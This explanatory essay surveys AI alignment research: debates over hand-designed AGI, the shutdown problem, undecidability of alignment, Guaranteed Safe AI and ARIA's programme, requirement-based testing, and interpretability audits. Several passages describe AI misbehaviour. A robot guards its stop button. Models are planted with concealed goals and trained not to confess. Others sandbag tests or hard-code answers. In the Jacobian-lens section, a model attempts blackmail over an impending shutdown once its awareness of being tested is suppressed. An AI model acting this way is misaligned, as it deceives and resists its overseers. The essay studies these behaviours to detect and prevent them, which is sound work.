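Mayer shares MIRI's complaint that training grows systems nobody can reason about. He wants to design the algorithms directly, then use the finished system for one narrow task that would remove the danger from other AI, such as uploading a human (copying a person's mind into a computer). He calls the technical problem very hard but is fairly sure it has a solution.

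The main component would be a program that builds a world model from experience. In the video game Minecraft, for instance, it would have to learn that "grab object" is a useful action from the changes between one moment and the next, and that "tree" is a useful concept from the arrangement of blocks at a single moment. The program would change only the world model and never rewrite itself, so anything people had proved about the program would still hold as the model changed.

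Choosing one task lets Mayer avoid writing down everything people value, but a narrow task isn't necessarily safe. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a superintelligent system that steals resources and kidnaps test subjects to achieve its goal of curing cancer. Uploading somebody would also require money, equipment and a human subject, and the machine would have to distinguish acceptable ways of getting them from unacceptable ones.

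A LessWrong commenter warned Mayer that a true account of how intelligence works might miss the parts that matter for alignment. Suppose someone explains how people get a sofa through a doorway by saying that one mental faculty recognizes the sofa, another rotates its shape and a third plans the movement. That explanation might be correct, but it doesn't explain where the concept of a sofa came from, or the wish not to scratch the door. Mayer agreed that this was a trap and thought most early AI researchers had fallen into it.

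### Whether the hard distinctions depend on the design

Byrnes's more basic objection was that the world is complicated, so any world model good enough for AGI will be enormous, and the machine will have to learn most of it without labels. Mayer accepted that his program might produce statements like "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483", but thought even this would be a lot of progress.

Byrnes thought it would be very little. He compared two image classifiers, a neural network of 100 million numbers and 5 million lines of ordinary code with a million meaningless variable names. The code is slightly easier to understand, but nobody could read it either. He added that present-day AI already has the division Mayer wants, because researchers understand gradient descent but not the networks it produces.

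Mayer's best answer was that whoever writes the builder can restrict what it builds. Programmers do this in a small way when they avoid "goto", a command that makes a program jump to some other line. This makes their programs easier to follow, whatever the programs do. Mayer hoped for a similar rule about world models. He also suggested that designers might be able to work out the smallest set of concepts a task requires and allow the machine only those, so that it couldn't think about manipulating people. They might also limit how many steps ahead it plans.

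Byrnes didn't think it would work to keep concepts about people out of the machine or to limit how many steps ahead it could plan. A machine designing a better solar cell will do better with more money and more experiments, and manipulating people is one way to get them, so concepts about people are useful for the task. They would also be difficult to keep out, because a program that can learn that there are cars by watching a street will also learn that there are humans. Suppose designing the cell honestly takes 30 steps and stealing a rival's design takes 12. Any planning limit that allows the honest plan also allows the theft, and the designers wouldn't know either number beforehand.

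He also pointed out that the distinctions that matter most for alignment, such as the difference between advising someone and manipulating them, have little to do with how a machine stores its knowledge. Suppose two financial advisers each persuade a customer to buy a fund, one by explaining the fees and the other by hiding them. Anyone trying to define the difference will ask whether the customer ended up with accurate beliefs, and perhaps whether the customer would object if they knew what the adviser was doing. These questions are the same whether a machine represents the customer as a list of sentences or as numbers in a network.

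So Byrnes suggested picking a format that everyone already knows, such as a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show how each fact affects the probability of others. People could then spend as long as they liked working out what makes something manipulation. If the format did matter, they would discover that too, without bringing AGI any closer.

This seems right about defining the distinction but less so about building it into a machine. At some point an engineer has to find the customer's beliefs in an actual world model, and then the model's format matters a great deal. Byrnes made much the same point about the costs in LeCun's design. Researchers could therefore define the distinction first, but they would have to leave some of the work of building it in until they knew the machine's design.

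Byrnes compared Mayer to someone who doesn't understand string theory but expects it to reveal a perpetual motion machine, which general principles already rule out. He thinks similar principles show that no account of world models will provide an obvious way to stop an AGI from manipulating people. The comparison makes his case sound stronger than it is, because the physical law against perpetual motion is extremely well tested. Byrnes has a good argument that manipulation is often useful, but that doesn't show that no design could prevent it.

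Another commenter gave a better reason to think hand design would help. If people wrote the planning machinery themselves, and it pursued whatever goal they put in a particular place, training would no longer determine the goal. That would solve much of the generalization problem, but not the specification problem. Someone replied that this would be an advance, but that the goal might still apply in unexpected ways to new situations, or shift as the machine learned.

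### Two meanings of "useful for alignment"

Mayer found it obvious that understanding intelligence would be very useful for alignment. Byrnes replied that it would certainly help people do alignment research, but wouldn't necessarily make an aligned AGI more likely. If he published the source code of a misaligned superintelligence tomorrow, he argued, alignment researchers would be able to learn a lot from it, but everyone would die.

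He also worried about an AGI that needs little computing power, which Mayer's approach might make possible. Many people could run such a program, so governments would find it much harder to control. Mayer agreed that nobody should release working code, and said that ideally nobody should even run it before knowing how to steer it.

Agreeing on secrecy doesn't settle whether to do the research. Let B be the chance of a good outcome without it, A the chance if the research succeeds and stays secret, L the chance if it leaks, and q the probability of a leak. The research improves the odds when

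(1 − q) · A + q · L > B, that is, when q < (A − B) / (A − L)

If B is 20%, A is 30% and L is 5%, the research is worth doing only if the probability of a leak is under 40%. These figures are invented, and nobody has good ones. But two people could agree about what Mayer's algorithms would reveal and still disagree about whether the research is worth doing, because only one of them trusts a small team to keep it secret. The same calculation applies to a result that MIRI feared might resemble probability theory.

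Secrecy also makes progress harder to check. Mayer notes that a video of a new algorithm learning Minecraft from scratch in a couple of days, without neural networks, would impress people with no technical knowledge. He doesn't have such an algorithm and says he wouldn't want to make it public if he did. He would therefore have good reason to hide the evidence most likely to win support for his approach.

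### Whether a theory of alignment would reveal how to build AGI

Mayer told his critics that people could probably work out alignment first if they had the time. Thane Ruthenis, another LessWrong writer, doubted this. He asked how anyone could keep an AGI aligned as it learns without knowing how it will change in response to its surroundings. He expected a formal definition of alignment to depend on a formal theory of intelligence, just as geometers can define a tetrahedron only after specifying what sort of space it is in.

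Mayer answered that mathematicians can reason about all solids with ten corners without describing any particular one. In the same way, researchers could perhaps prove something about every machine that changes only in certain ways, such as machines that never modify themselves if they expect to achieve less as a result. Ruthenis replied that someone would need to program exactly those restrictions into a machine to make it generally intelligent. He called the theory of intelligent agents the "negative image" of the theory of alignment, and thought a robust alignment scheme would probably be trivial to turn into a recipe for AGI.

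Mayer's counterexample was the stop button. The problem, which Soares and Fallenstein call the shutdown problem, is to give a machine preferences that make it shut down when someone presses a button, without making it want to cause or prevent the press. If a robot expects to score 10 for finishing its job and 0 for being switched off, it gains by guarding the button. If its designers add a bonus of 15 for being switched off, it gains by pressing the button itself. With a bonus of exactly 10 it has no preference, which is roughly the idea behind utility indifference. This answer is incomplete because a robot that doesn't care about the button has no reason to avoid breaking it by accident. But someone could find a complete answer and still not know how to make a robot learn Minecraft. Ruthenis agreed that partial results might be like this.

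His claim about a full solution is harder to judge because it depends on what form the solution takes. It might be an addition to any suitable learner, which someone would still have to supply. It might be a test for finished designs, and recognizing a correct answer is often much easier than finding one. Only a solution that describes the whole machine, including how it learns, would contain the recipe. Ruthenis argues that a goal can't survive learning unless its designers understand the learning, which is a reason to expect a solution of this kind. That understanding may well require a theory of what all capable learners have in common, but such a theory can be a very long way from a working machine, as with AIXI, which completely describes an ideal learner that nobody can run.

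Still, the example of Google DeepMind's founders is a reason not to rely on that gap. According to *MIRI's Approach*, they named the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, which described in theory how to solve reinforcement learning problems, as one of four signs that it was time to start work on AGI. The thesis contained no practical method, but it helped persuade capable people that they could look for one. A full theory of alignment could persuade people in the same way, even if it left out most of the engineering.

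### Which problem to solve first

Some of this dispute is about logic, and more thought could settle it without anyone building anything. One such question is whether the definition of manipulation depends on the format of a world model, and Byrnes has the stronger argument on it. Another is whether every full solution to alignment contains a design for AGI. Ruthenis hasn't shown that it does, though a solution that taught people nothing about intelligence would be surprising.

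When a commenter complained that Mayer's plan sounded like advancing capabilities now and working out alignment later, Mayer replied that working out alignment first might be safer if people could coordinate, but that it was slower and there wasn't time. He also thinks that studying intelligence itself is the quickest way to learn to think about alignment. He compares many of the standard alignment problems to modern memory chips, which are slow to understand directly but fairly easy for someone who has started with simple logic gates.

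Byrnes draws the opposite conclusion from the shortage of time. Mayer had defended his project by saying that any route to AGI would produce a world model that is hard to read. Byrnes answered that if every route has this problem, it should be solved before anyone goes further along any of them. His advice also carries less risk. If the work on manipulation or the stop button fails, the researchers have lost some years, whereas if only the first half of Mayer's project succeeds, he will have a secret algorithm for AGI and no safe way to use it.

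## What can be proved about a system whose design is known

Mayer wants to write his program by hand partly so that people can prove things about it before they run it. Suppose this approach succeeds, and an engineer has all the code for a household robot. The engineer would like to prove that the robot will never carry a knife within a metre of a person. A tool that could take any robot's code and determine whether the robot will ever do this would be even better.

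### No checker works for every program

Nobody can build a tool that correctly decides, for every program, whether it is aligned. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns yes-or-no properties of what a program does, as opposed to properties of its code, such as length. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI, since an AI system is a program and alignment, once defined precisely, is a property of what the program does.

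The proof starts from Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the paper, compares this to a library catalogue that predicts whether each book will have a sequel. One author looks up his own book and does the opposite of what the catalogue predicts, so the catalogue is wrong about that book. Similarly, a program can run any tool meant to predict whether programs finish on its own code, then do the opposite of what the tool predicts.

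Now suppose somebody did have a perfect knife checker. Take any program M and write robot code with two steps:

1. Run M and ignore its result.
2. Carry a knife past the nearest person.

The robot breaks the knife rule exactly when M finishes. The knife checker would therefore reveal whether M finishes, whatever M is, and Turing showed that no tool can do this. (Some properties are ones that a robot stuck on step 1 would lack. For those, the same argument works with a second step that gives the robot the property.)

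M could be a search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether there is one. An engineer could read and understand all of this robot's code in a minute and still not know whether the robot is safe.

Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but it doesn't stop anyone from proving that a particular robot is safe. For example, we can prove that a robot with no arms will never carry a knife. The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and an engineer can refuse to build any robot that gets this answer, such as the one that searches for even numbers, which nobody needs.

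Real computers have finite memory, so in principle someone could check every case, but in practice there are far too many. Even for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possibilities, or about 10²³⁶. Cleverer methods don't check inputs one by one, but *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. For every known method, the worst-case time therefore grows exponentially with the size of the problem, though a particular network may be much easier to check.

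### Building systems from checked parts

Melo and colleagues conclude that engineers should build alignment in from the start instead of training an arbitrary system and then trying to verify it. They would start from a few components that provably have the desired property and combine them in ways that preserve it. Any system built this way also has the property, whatever its size. For example, each layer of a standard neural network finishes after a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so a network of 50 layers does too.

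For alignment, they suggest putting a judge J at the end of the system. J looks at the input i and the output o, and returns 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. The system then follows one rule:

send o if J(i, o) = 1; otherwise send a default output that J accepts

Every output now passes J, and the proof takes two lines. It requires no knowledge of the network except that it finishes running. The proof is this simple because all the difficulty has moved into defining J. If J passed only misaligned outputs, the same method would produce a provably misaligned system. Melo and colleagues accept that defining J is the main obstacle in practice, which is the specification problem again.

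The method also assumes that every input has an acceptable output, which may not be true if the robot is already holding the knife when the toddler crawls up to it.

Another difficulty is that an AI agent runs a model in a loop, acting on each output, while J checks each output separately. The robot might put a knife down on a low table and then leave the room. Each action is fine by itself, but together they leave the knife unattended. The agent might also never stop. Melo and colleagues propose either a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps, or a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter seems much safer, because a penalty works only if the system pursues the objective that contains it, and the generalization problem means a trained system may not.

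Halting alone doesn't make alignment decidable, although the title of the journal version says that machines that halt "resolve" its undecidability. Consider a robot that reads a number n, tests whether the nth even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and grabs a knife if it isn't. The robot halts for every n, but proving that it never grabs the knife would prove Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742. A fixed limit on the number of steps is enough, because the robot can then read only a limited amount of input, which leaves a finite (if enormous) number of cases. Melo and colleagues say that halting would make it possible to check alignment but wouldn't make any system aligned.

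### Guaranteed Safe AI

A judge that sees only inputs and outputs can't easily tell whether an output will hurt someone. "Move the arm 30 centimetres left" is harmless in an empty kitchen. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper whose co-authors include Bengio and Russell, therefore add a description of the world. Their proposal has three components:

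- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect everything that matters for safety. It is separate from any world model inside the AI, and ideally people can read it.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

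For the robot, the verifier might prove that, under a model of the kitchen, the probability of a knife coming within a metre of a person on any day is at most one in a million. The model would include how the arm moves, how often the camera misses something, and how fast toddlers crawl. The proof covers every situation that the model allows, including those nobody thought to test. It doesn't show that toddlers really crawl at that speed, or rule out dangers that the specification omits. A robot that is careful with knives but drops a pan of boiling water would still meet the specification.

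LeCun's guardrails rely on the robot's own predictions, whereas here outsiders can audit the model. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the guarantee holds even if the AI remains uninterpretable, as long as the verifier can establish that the AI or its output meets the specification. Similarly, a teacher can check a student's proof without knowing how the student thought of it. If this works, alignment mostly requires knowledge of kitchens and of what families want, and little knowledge of how to design intelligence.

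Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can interpret to models formally derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from none at all to one that covers everything people might want in every context. Ordinary testing is near the bottom of the eleven grades of verifier, and they think only the top three give strong guarantees.

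They also explain that a safety specification, unlike a reward function, must be possible to satisfy completely, so that the system has no reason to keep optimizing once it has done so. This should make the system less likely to exploit flaws in the specification.

Some specifications are fairly easy to write. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens, and a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. A chatbot that never gives harmful advice is much harder to specify, since whether advice is harmful can depend on almost any fact about the world. Engineers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would have to find its beliefs inside a trained network. The paper's example of a household robot requires "ensuring no harm comes to humans" but doesn't define harm.

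### The kitchen is not in the proof

An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the damage a faulty model can do. Suppose a system is provably safe over n steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system will then be safe in reality with probability at least

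(1 − ε)ⁿ

LeCun used a formula of the same form against language models. If the robot acts once a second and ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee is 70% after an hour and 34% after three, which is weaker than people expect from a mathematical proof. To keep it at 99% for a year, ε would have to be about one in three billion. These percentages are minimums, and the robot may do much better, because many wrong predictions do no harm.

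Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee gets weaker where the model is less reliable. People are the hardest part to model. They concede that an interpretable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an AGI, so anyone who needed one would have to build the intelligence before proving anything safe. To avoid this, they suggest that the model list everything a person might do, and that the verifier prove the robot safe in every case. For example, the toddler could crawl in any direction at up to a certain speed. This seems workable, but it makes the robot very cautious, like the worst-case planner that left the knives on the table.

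Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI is dangerous because it can carry out complicated plans reliably, then it must be possible to predict the world well. That is true, but people might not be able to read the predictions, which could exist only as numbers in the AI's own network. They admit that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

The best reply from advocates of such proofs is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Someone who tests a driverless car for a million miles assumes that road conditions will stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive around these cars once they get used to them. Having explicit assumptions is a good reason to prefer a proof to a test when both depend on similar ones, but it isn't a reason to believe the assumptions.

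Even computers can behave in ways that a formal model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The circuit that picked up radio signals from a nearby computer also relied on physical properties that its design left out. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to close such gaps by verifying the hardware too, starting with simple sensors and memory chips.

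### The British programme in 2026

Dalrymple set up a programme, Safeguarded AI, to put these ideas into practice. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government, is backing it with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The programme's original aim, in 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The organizers hoped this would build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies what the AI does.

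They have since changed the plan a lot. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialized AI systems to building tools for modelling and verification. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI companies' ordinary models would probably soon be able to do most of what the specialized ones were for. Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme, which Ammann now directs and Dalrymple advises, ends in late 2027.

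ARIA then cancelled a planned funding round for applications that control physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. It had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than as a general-purpose chatbot. It says progress has since disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects such as containing AI agents and protecting the code on Android phones. Formally verified software has already withstood sustained attacks by experts in HACMS, an American military research programme, including on a crewed helicopter. But the work of writing proofs has grown quickly with the size of the software. The hope is that AI agents will write both the code and the proof, while a small trusted program checks the proof. Dalrymple thinks a proof is harder for an AI to cheat than ordinary testing, because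 it has to cover every case.

Software such as a firewall is probably the best place to start proving systems safe, because its specification is about data packets rather than people's welfare, and it interacts mostly with other software. A household assistant differs in both respects, so success with firewalls would be weak evidence that anyone can prove an assistant safe.

Ammann recognizes that as AI does more of the proving, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check. Part of the programme addresses how the people affected should agree on them. She also lists how much AI systems can help with this work as an open question, since that depends partly on how aligned they are.

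### Testing requirements the system has not seen

Statistics offers another kind of guarantee, which doesn't require a model of the kitchen. The usual theory of learning from examples is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". A designer chooses a loss function ℓ, which scores a model's mistakes, and a distribution D, which determines how often each kind of example comes up. The theory gives the number of examples needed for the model's average loss on them to be close to its average loss on new examples from D. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, point out that both averages use the same ℓ and D. If these don't capture what the designer wanted, even an accurate estimate of the average loss doesn't show whether the model will do it.

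The main example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that model A's loss is 0.01 lower than model B's on ordinary roads but 100 higher in emergencies, which make up one scene in 100,000. Emergencies then raise A's average loss by only 0.001 relative to B's, so A scores better overall even though it is much more likely to crash.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua replace the single objective with a large collection of requirements, a framework they call Aligned-PAC learning. Each requirement is a triple (ℓ, D, τ), where τ is the highest acceptable loss. One requirement might be that the car steers roughly as people do on ordinary roads, and another that it hits an obstacle in very few emergencies. A further distribution, T, determines how likely each requirement is to come up. The aim is to find a model h that makes this probability as small as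 possible:

P( E[ℓ(h, x)] > τ )

Here (ℓ, D, τ) is a requirement drawn at random from T, and E is the average over examples x from D. The formula gives the probability that the model fails a randomly chosen requirement. Doing better than τ on one requirement doesn't offset failing another, so smooth steering can't make up for crashes. The designer can also make emergencies a large share of T even though they are rare on the road.

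Designers write many partial requirements instead of trying to capture everything they want in one formula, then train the model on some of the requirements and test it on others. This turns part of the specification problem into a generalization problem.

Their first theorem shows how much testing this takes. It assumes that all losses and thresholds are between 0 and 1. The model's score on a requirement is the square of the amount by which its loss exceeds τ, or zero if it doesn't. Let R be the average score over T, and let R₀ be the average over the requirements used in training. The gap between them,

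G = R − R₀

measures how far success in training overstates success in general. To estimate R, a tester draws N fresh requirements from T and tries the model on k fresh examples of each. To estimate R₀, the tester does the same with N random picks from the training requirements. The difference is within ε of the true gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up

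For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, N is 800 × ln 80, which rounds up to 3,506, and k is 10. So the tester needs 3,506 fresh requirements with 10 examples each. Testing the training requirements takes the same number of examples, so the total is 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120.

Half of the permitted error comes from the tester's random draw of requirements. With N = 3,506, this contributes at most √(ln 80 / 7,012), or 0.025, to each average. The other half comes from having only ten examples of each requirement. A model exactly at the threshold will sometimes look worse than it is and sometimes better, but only looking worse changes its score, because the score can't go below zero. With k = 10, this adds at most 1/(4k), which is also 0.025. Each average can therefore be wrong by up to 0.05, and their difference by up to 0.1.

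An error of 0.1 is bigger than it sounds, because the scores are squares. A model that satisfied all its training requirements and missed every unseen one by 0.3 would have a gap of only 0.09, so the test could show no gap. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe a more efficient method, which needs roughly a hundred times as many examples for ten times the precision, instead of a thousand times as many. They prove that no method can improve on that rate in general.

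A pass-or-fail test needs fewer examples. By another of their theorems, a model that violates more than 10% of requirements by more than 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of passing a test of 60 random requirements with 35 examples each, or 2,100 examples in total.

All these results hold for any model, whatever is going on inside it, but only relative to T. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to construct a T that represents what people want. They suggest that an AI could generate the requirements from a description of the intended behaviour, but worry that it might share blind spots with the model it is testing. The robot can pass 3,506 requirements and still put the cat in the oven if neither the designers nor the AI included a requirement that rules this out.

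They also acknowledge that they haven't shown when training on some requirements leads to success on others. They do have a training method that repeatedly trains a new model with more weight on the requirements that earlier models failed, then picks one of the models at random each time the system runs. With high probability, the resulting system satisfies the training requirements on average. But this result assumes that some model can comfortably satisfy all the requirements, and that ordinary training always gets close to the best model for any set of weights on them. The tests also apply to a finished model. If developers use the results to improve it, they need fresh requirements for the next test.

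Another assumption is that the model behaves the same way in use as in the test. Großmann cites an experiment in which models refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks after being fine-tuned on texts about evaluation procedures. This suggests that a model that recognizes a test may look safer than it is.

### Whether general guarantees are possible

Großmann argues that general guarantees may be unavailable for complex systems in open-ended use, even after somebody has specified the goal. He accepts that narrow guarantees are possible, such as that an agent will take only actions on an approved list. He considers Guaranteed Safe AI a different route to safety, but says its guarantees are conditional on the specification and on a world model that would be hard to get right in a changing environment.

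Much of his case consists of results like Rice's theorem and the NP-completeness proof, which describe worst cases. He thinks this is fair because a general guarantee has to cover them. He is right about a procedure meant to certify every system, but developers choose which system to deploy, and they need only one that is both capable and verifiable. The hardness results don't rule out such a system. Neither does the lack of one today, though it is a reason not to count on having one soon.

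He also gives an example of how a valid guarantee can fail to cover a risk. A model has to build a secure chat application, and its rules forbid it to attack software. It finds an unknown flaw in a widely used encryption library, so it avoids one function by using an odd workaround. The model hasn't attacked anything, and a proof that it never will could be correct. But anyone who reads the code and wonders about the workaround may discover the flaw.

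Großmann's other main point is that rare failures become frequent when a system is widely used. If a system fails once in a million uses and people use it 100 million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. Whether that matters depends on how serious the failures are. A hundred bad recipes are a nuisance, but a single failure could do serious harm if it involves an agent copying itself to other machines.

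Testing is a poor way to rule out failures this rare. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million trials without failure, under the same conditions as real use. A proof can cover a rare case before it happens, provided the world model includes it.

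## Trained neural networks examined from the inside

Researchers can also look inside a network for the cause of a rare failure before it happens. Mayer hoped to make this easy by writing the algorithms by hand, but most interpretability researchers start with a trained network. They have recovered nearly the whole algorithm of some very small networks, but not of the large ones that companies sell.

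### A network that adds by turning wheels

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a tiny network to add modulo 113. This is like arithmetic on a clock with 113 hours, where 50 + 80 is 17 because 130 − 113 = 17. The network was a transformer, like today's language models, but with only one layer. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

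The network soon got every training pair right but still failed on most unseen pairs, because it had memorized answers instead of learning to add. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

To see what the network had learned, imagine a wheel with 113 evenly spaced marks. Turn it by 50 marks, then by 80 more, and it goes past a full turn and stops at mark 17. The network does the equivalent with several wheels at once. On wheel k, each unit turns the wheel by k marks instead of one, so the number a corresponds to the angle

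wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113

The network represents this angle by its cosine and sine, which give the position of a point on the wheel's rim. It then combines the two turns using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) · cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) · sin(wₖb)

sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) · cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) · sin(wₖb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score on each wheel:

cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

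The right answer turns the wheel back to where it started, which gives the highest possible score, 1. One wheel isn't enough, though. On wheel 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 is off by 8 × 14 = 112 marks, just one short of a full turn, so it scores almost as well as the right answer. The network therefore adds up the scores from five wheels. For 50 + 80, with all the wheels counting equally (in the real network their weights differ), the right answer 17 and the wrong answer 25 score as follows:

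| Wheel (k) | Score for 17 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 |

Plotted against c, each wheel's score is a wave, and the five waves all peak together only at the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by removing frequencies from the network. Its performance fell to chance without the five key frequencies, but improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies. The adding mechanism grew gradually during training, while accuracy on unseen pairs was still low. The sudden jump in accuracy came later, as training removed the memorized answers.

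Memorizing and adding fit the training pairs equally well, like the slippers and whatever was by the front door, but the researchers could tell them apart by looking inside the network. Mechanistic understanding had seemed to offer this kind of help with the generalization problem. The researchers could also judge whether the mechanism was right, because they already knew what 50 + 80 modulo 113 should be. Suppose the designers had wanted ordinary addition and trained the network on remainders by mistake. They would have found the same five wheels working perfectly, and they could not have discovered the mistake by studying the wheels.

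### Looking for a goal that somebody planted

Nobody can list the right outputs for a language model in advance, so researchers plant a bad goal in a model to test whether they can find it. Companies often train chatbots using a reward model, a second network that scores answers. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to believe that reward models have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate or for answers that recommend bottled water. The model learned to satisfy these biases and hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

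People can sometimes find a goal that a model conceals. But the game had only four teams, too few to measure how much it helps to have access to the model's internals, its training data or just its answers, and nobody can play again once they know the solution. In a later game, where investigators had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, sending inputs and reading outputs was not enough.

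Sheshadri and colleagues built a repeatable version with an AI investigator in place of the teams. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an attempt counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right.

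The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which didn't look inside the model, raised this to 58%. It used another AI to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's internals raised success on the easiest group of models from about 40% to 47% on average. On the models with the toughest training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone.

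One of these tools was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into features that people can often label. When the model being examined was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator discovered this in 1 run out of 16 without the tool and in 8 with it, but in 15 with each of two tools that didn't look inside the network. Another model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which was good evidence, but the investigator didn't understand what it pointed to, asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

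These results count against the claim that looking inside is already the best way to find a bad goal. They don't show that the information is absent, since a skilled person might find more than this investigator did. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, because narrow training tends to leave clear traces. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports an even easier test, in which nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage. A person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones.

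### Reading words that a model has not written

By July 2026, researchers at Anthropic could read some of what a large model was working on before it wrote anything. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a method they call the Jacobian lens. Let hₗ be the list of numbers that layer l of the network passes on, and h_final the list after the last layer, from which the model works out its next word. They measured how a small change in hₗ affects h_final, both at the same word and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

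Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ

Multiplying hₗ by Jₗ and then applying the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of words that this activity tends to make the model output, now or later. The averaging picks out concepts the model could express in words in many situations, whether or not it does so in this one.

Researchers tested the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, in a scenario where it reads a company's emails and learns that an executive who plans to shut the model down that day is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "threatening". It also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognized the test. When the researchers removed the directions in the network's activity that corresponded to words like "fake" and "fictional", the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from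 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs.

This result is useful because the ordinary test had made the model look safer than it was. The model still refused in the great majority of the altered runs, usually on ethical grounds, so the result isn't evidence that it behaves well only when it thinks somebody is watching.

The lens also picked up the goal that Marks and colleagues had planted. When the model was asked for 17 times 23, its top 25 words included "reward" and "bias". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the planted goal. But the researchers knew which words to count, and someone who didn't would have to notice them among ordinary entries such as "assistant" and "bot". Comparing the model with a clean version would make them stand out, but with a new model nobody can be sure which version is clean.

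The lens also misses things. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), two neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the work discuss an experiment with a Spanish text. When the researchers replaced the model's internal "Spanish" with "French", its answers identified the passage as French and gave the word for hello as "Bonjour", but it kept writing in Spanish. The representations the lens reads guide deliberate reasoning, but a lot of routine behaviour doesn't depend on them. Gurnee and colleagues accept that a well-practised bad habit might not depend on them either. The lens also names only concepts that fit in a single token, and some of its readings make no sense.

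### Changing a goal and choosing one

Finding a bad goal is only useful if developers can act on it. The simplest response is to train the model until the warning signs disappear, but this might just teach it to hide them. If developers penalized Claude whenever the lens showed "fake", it might keep faking results but represent the faking some other way. Byrnes has the same worry about punishing an AI for getting caught, though here the penalty is for what happens inside the network.

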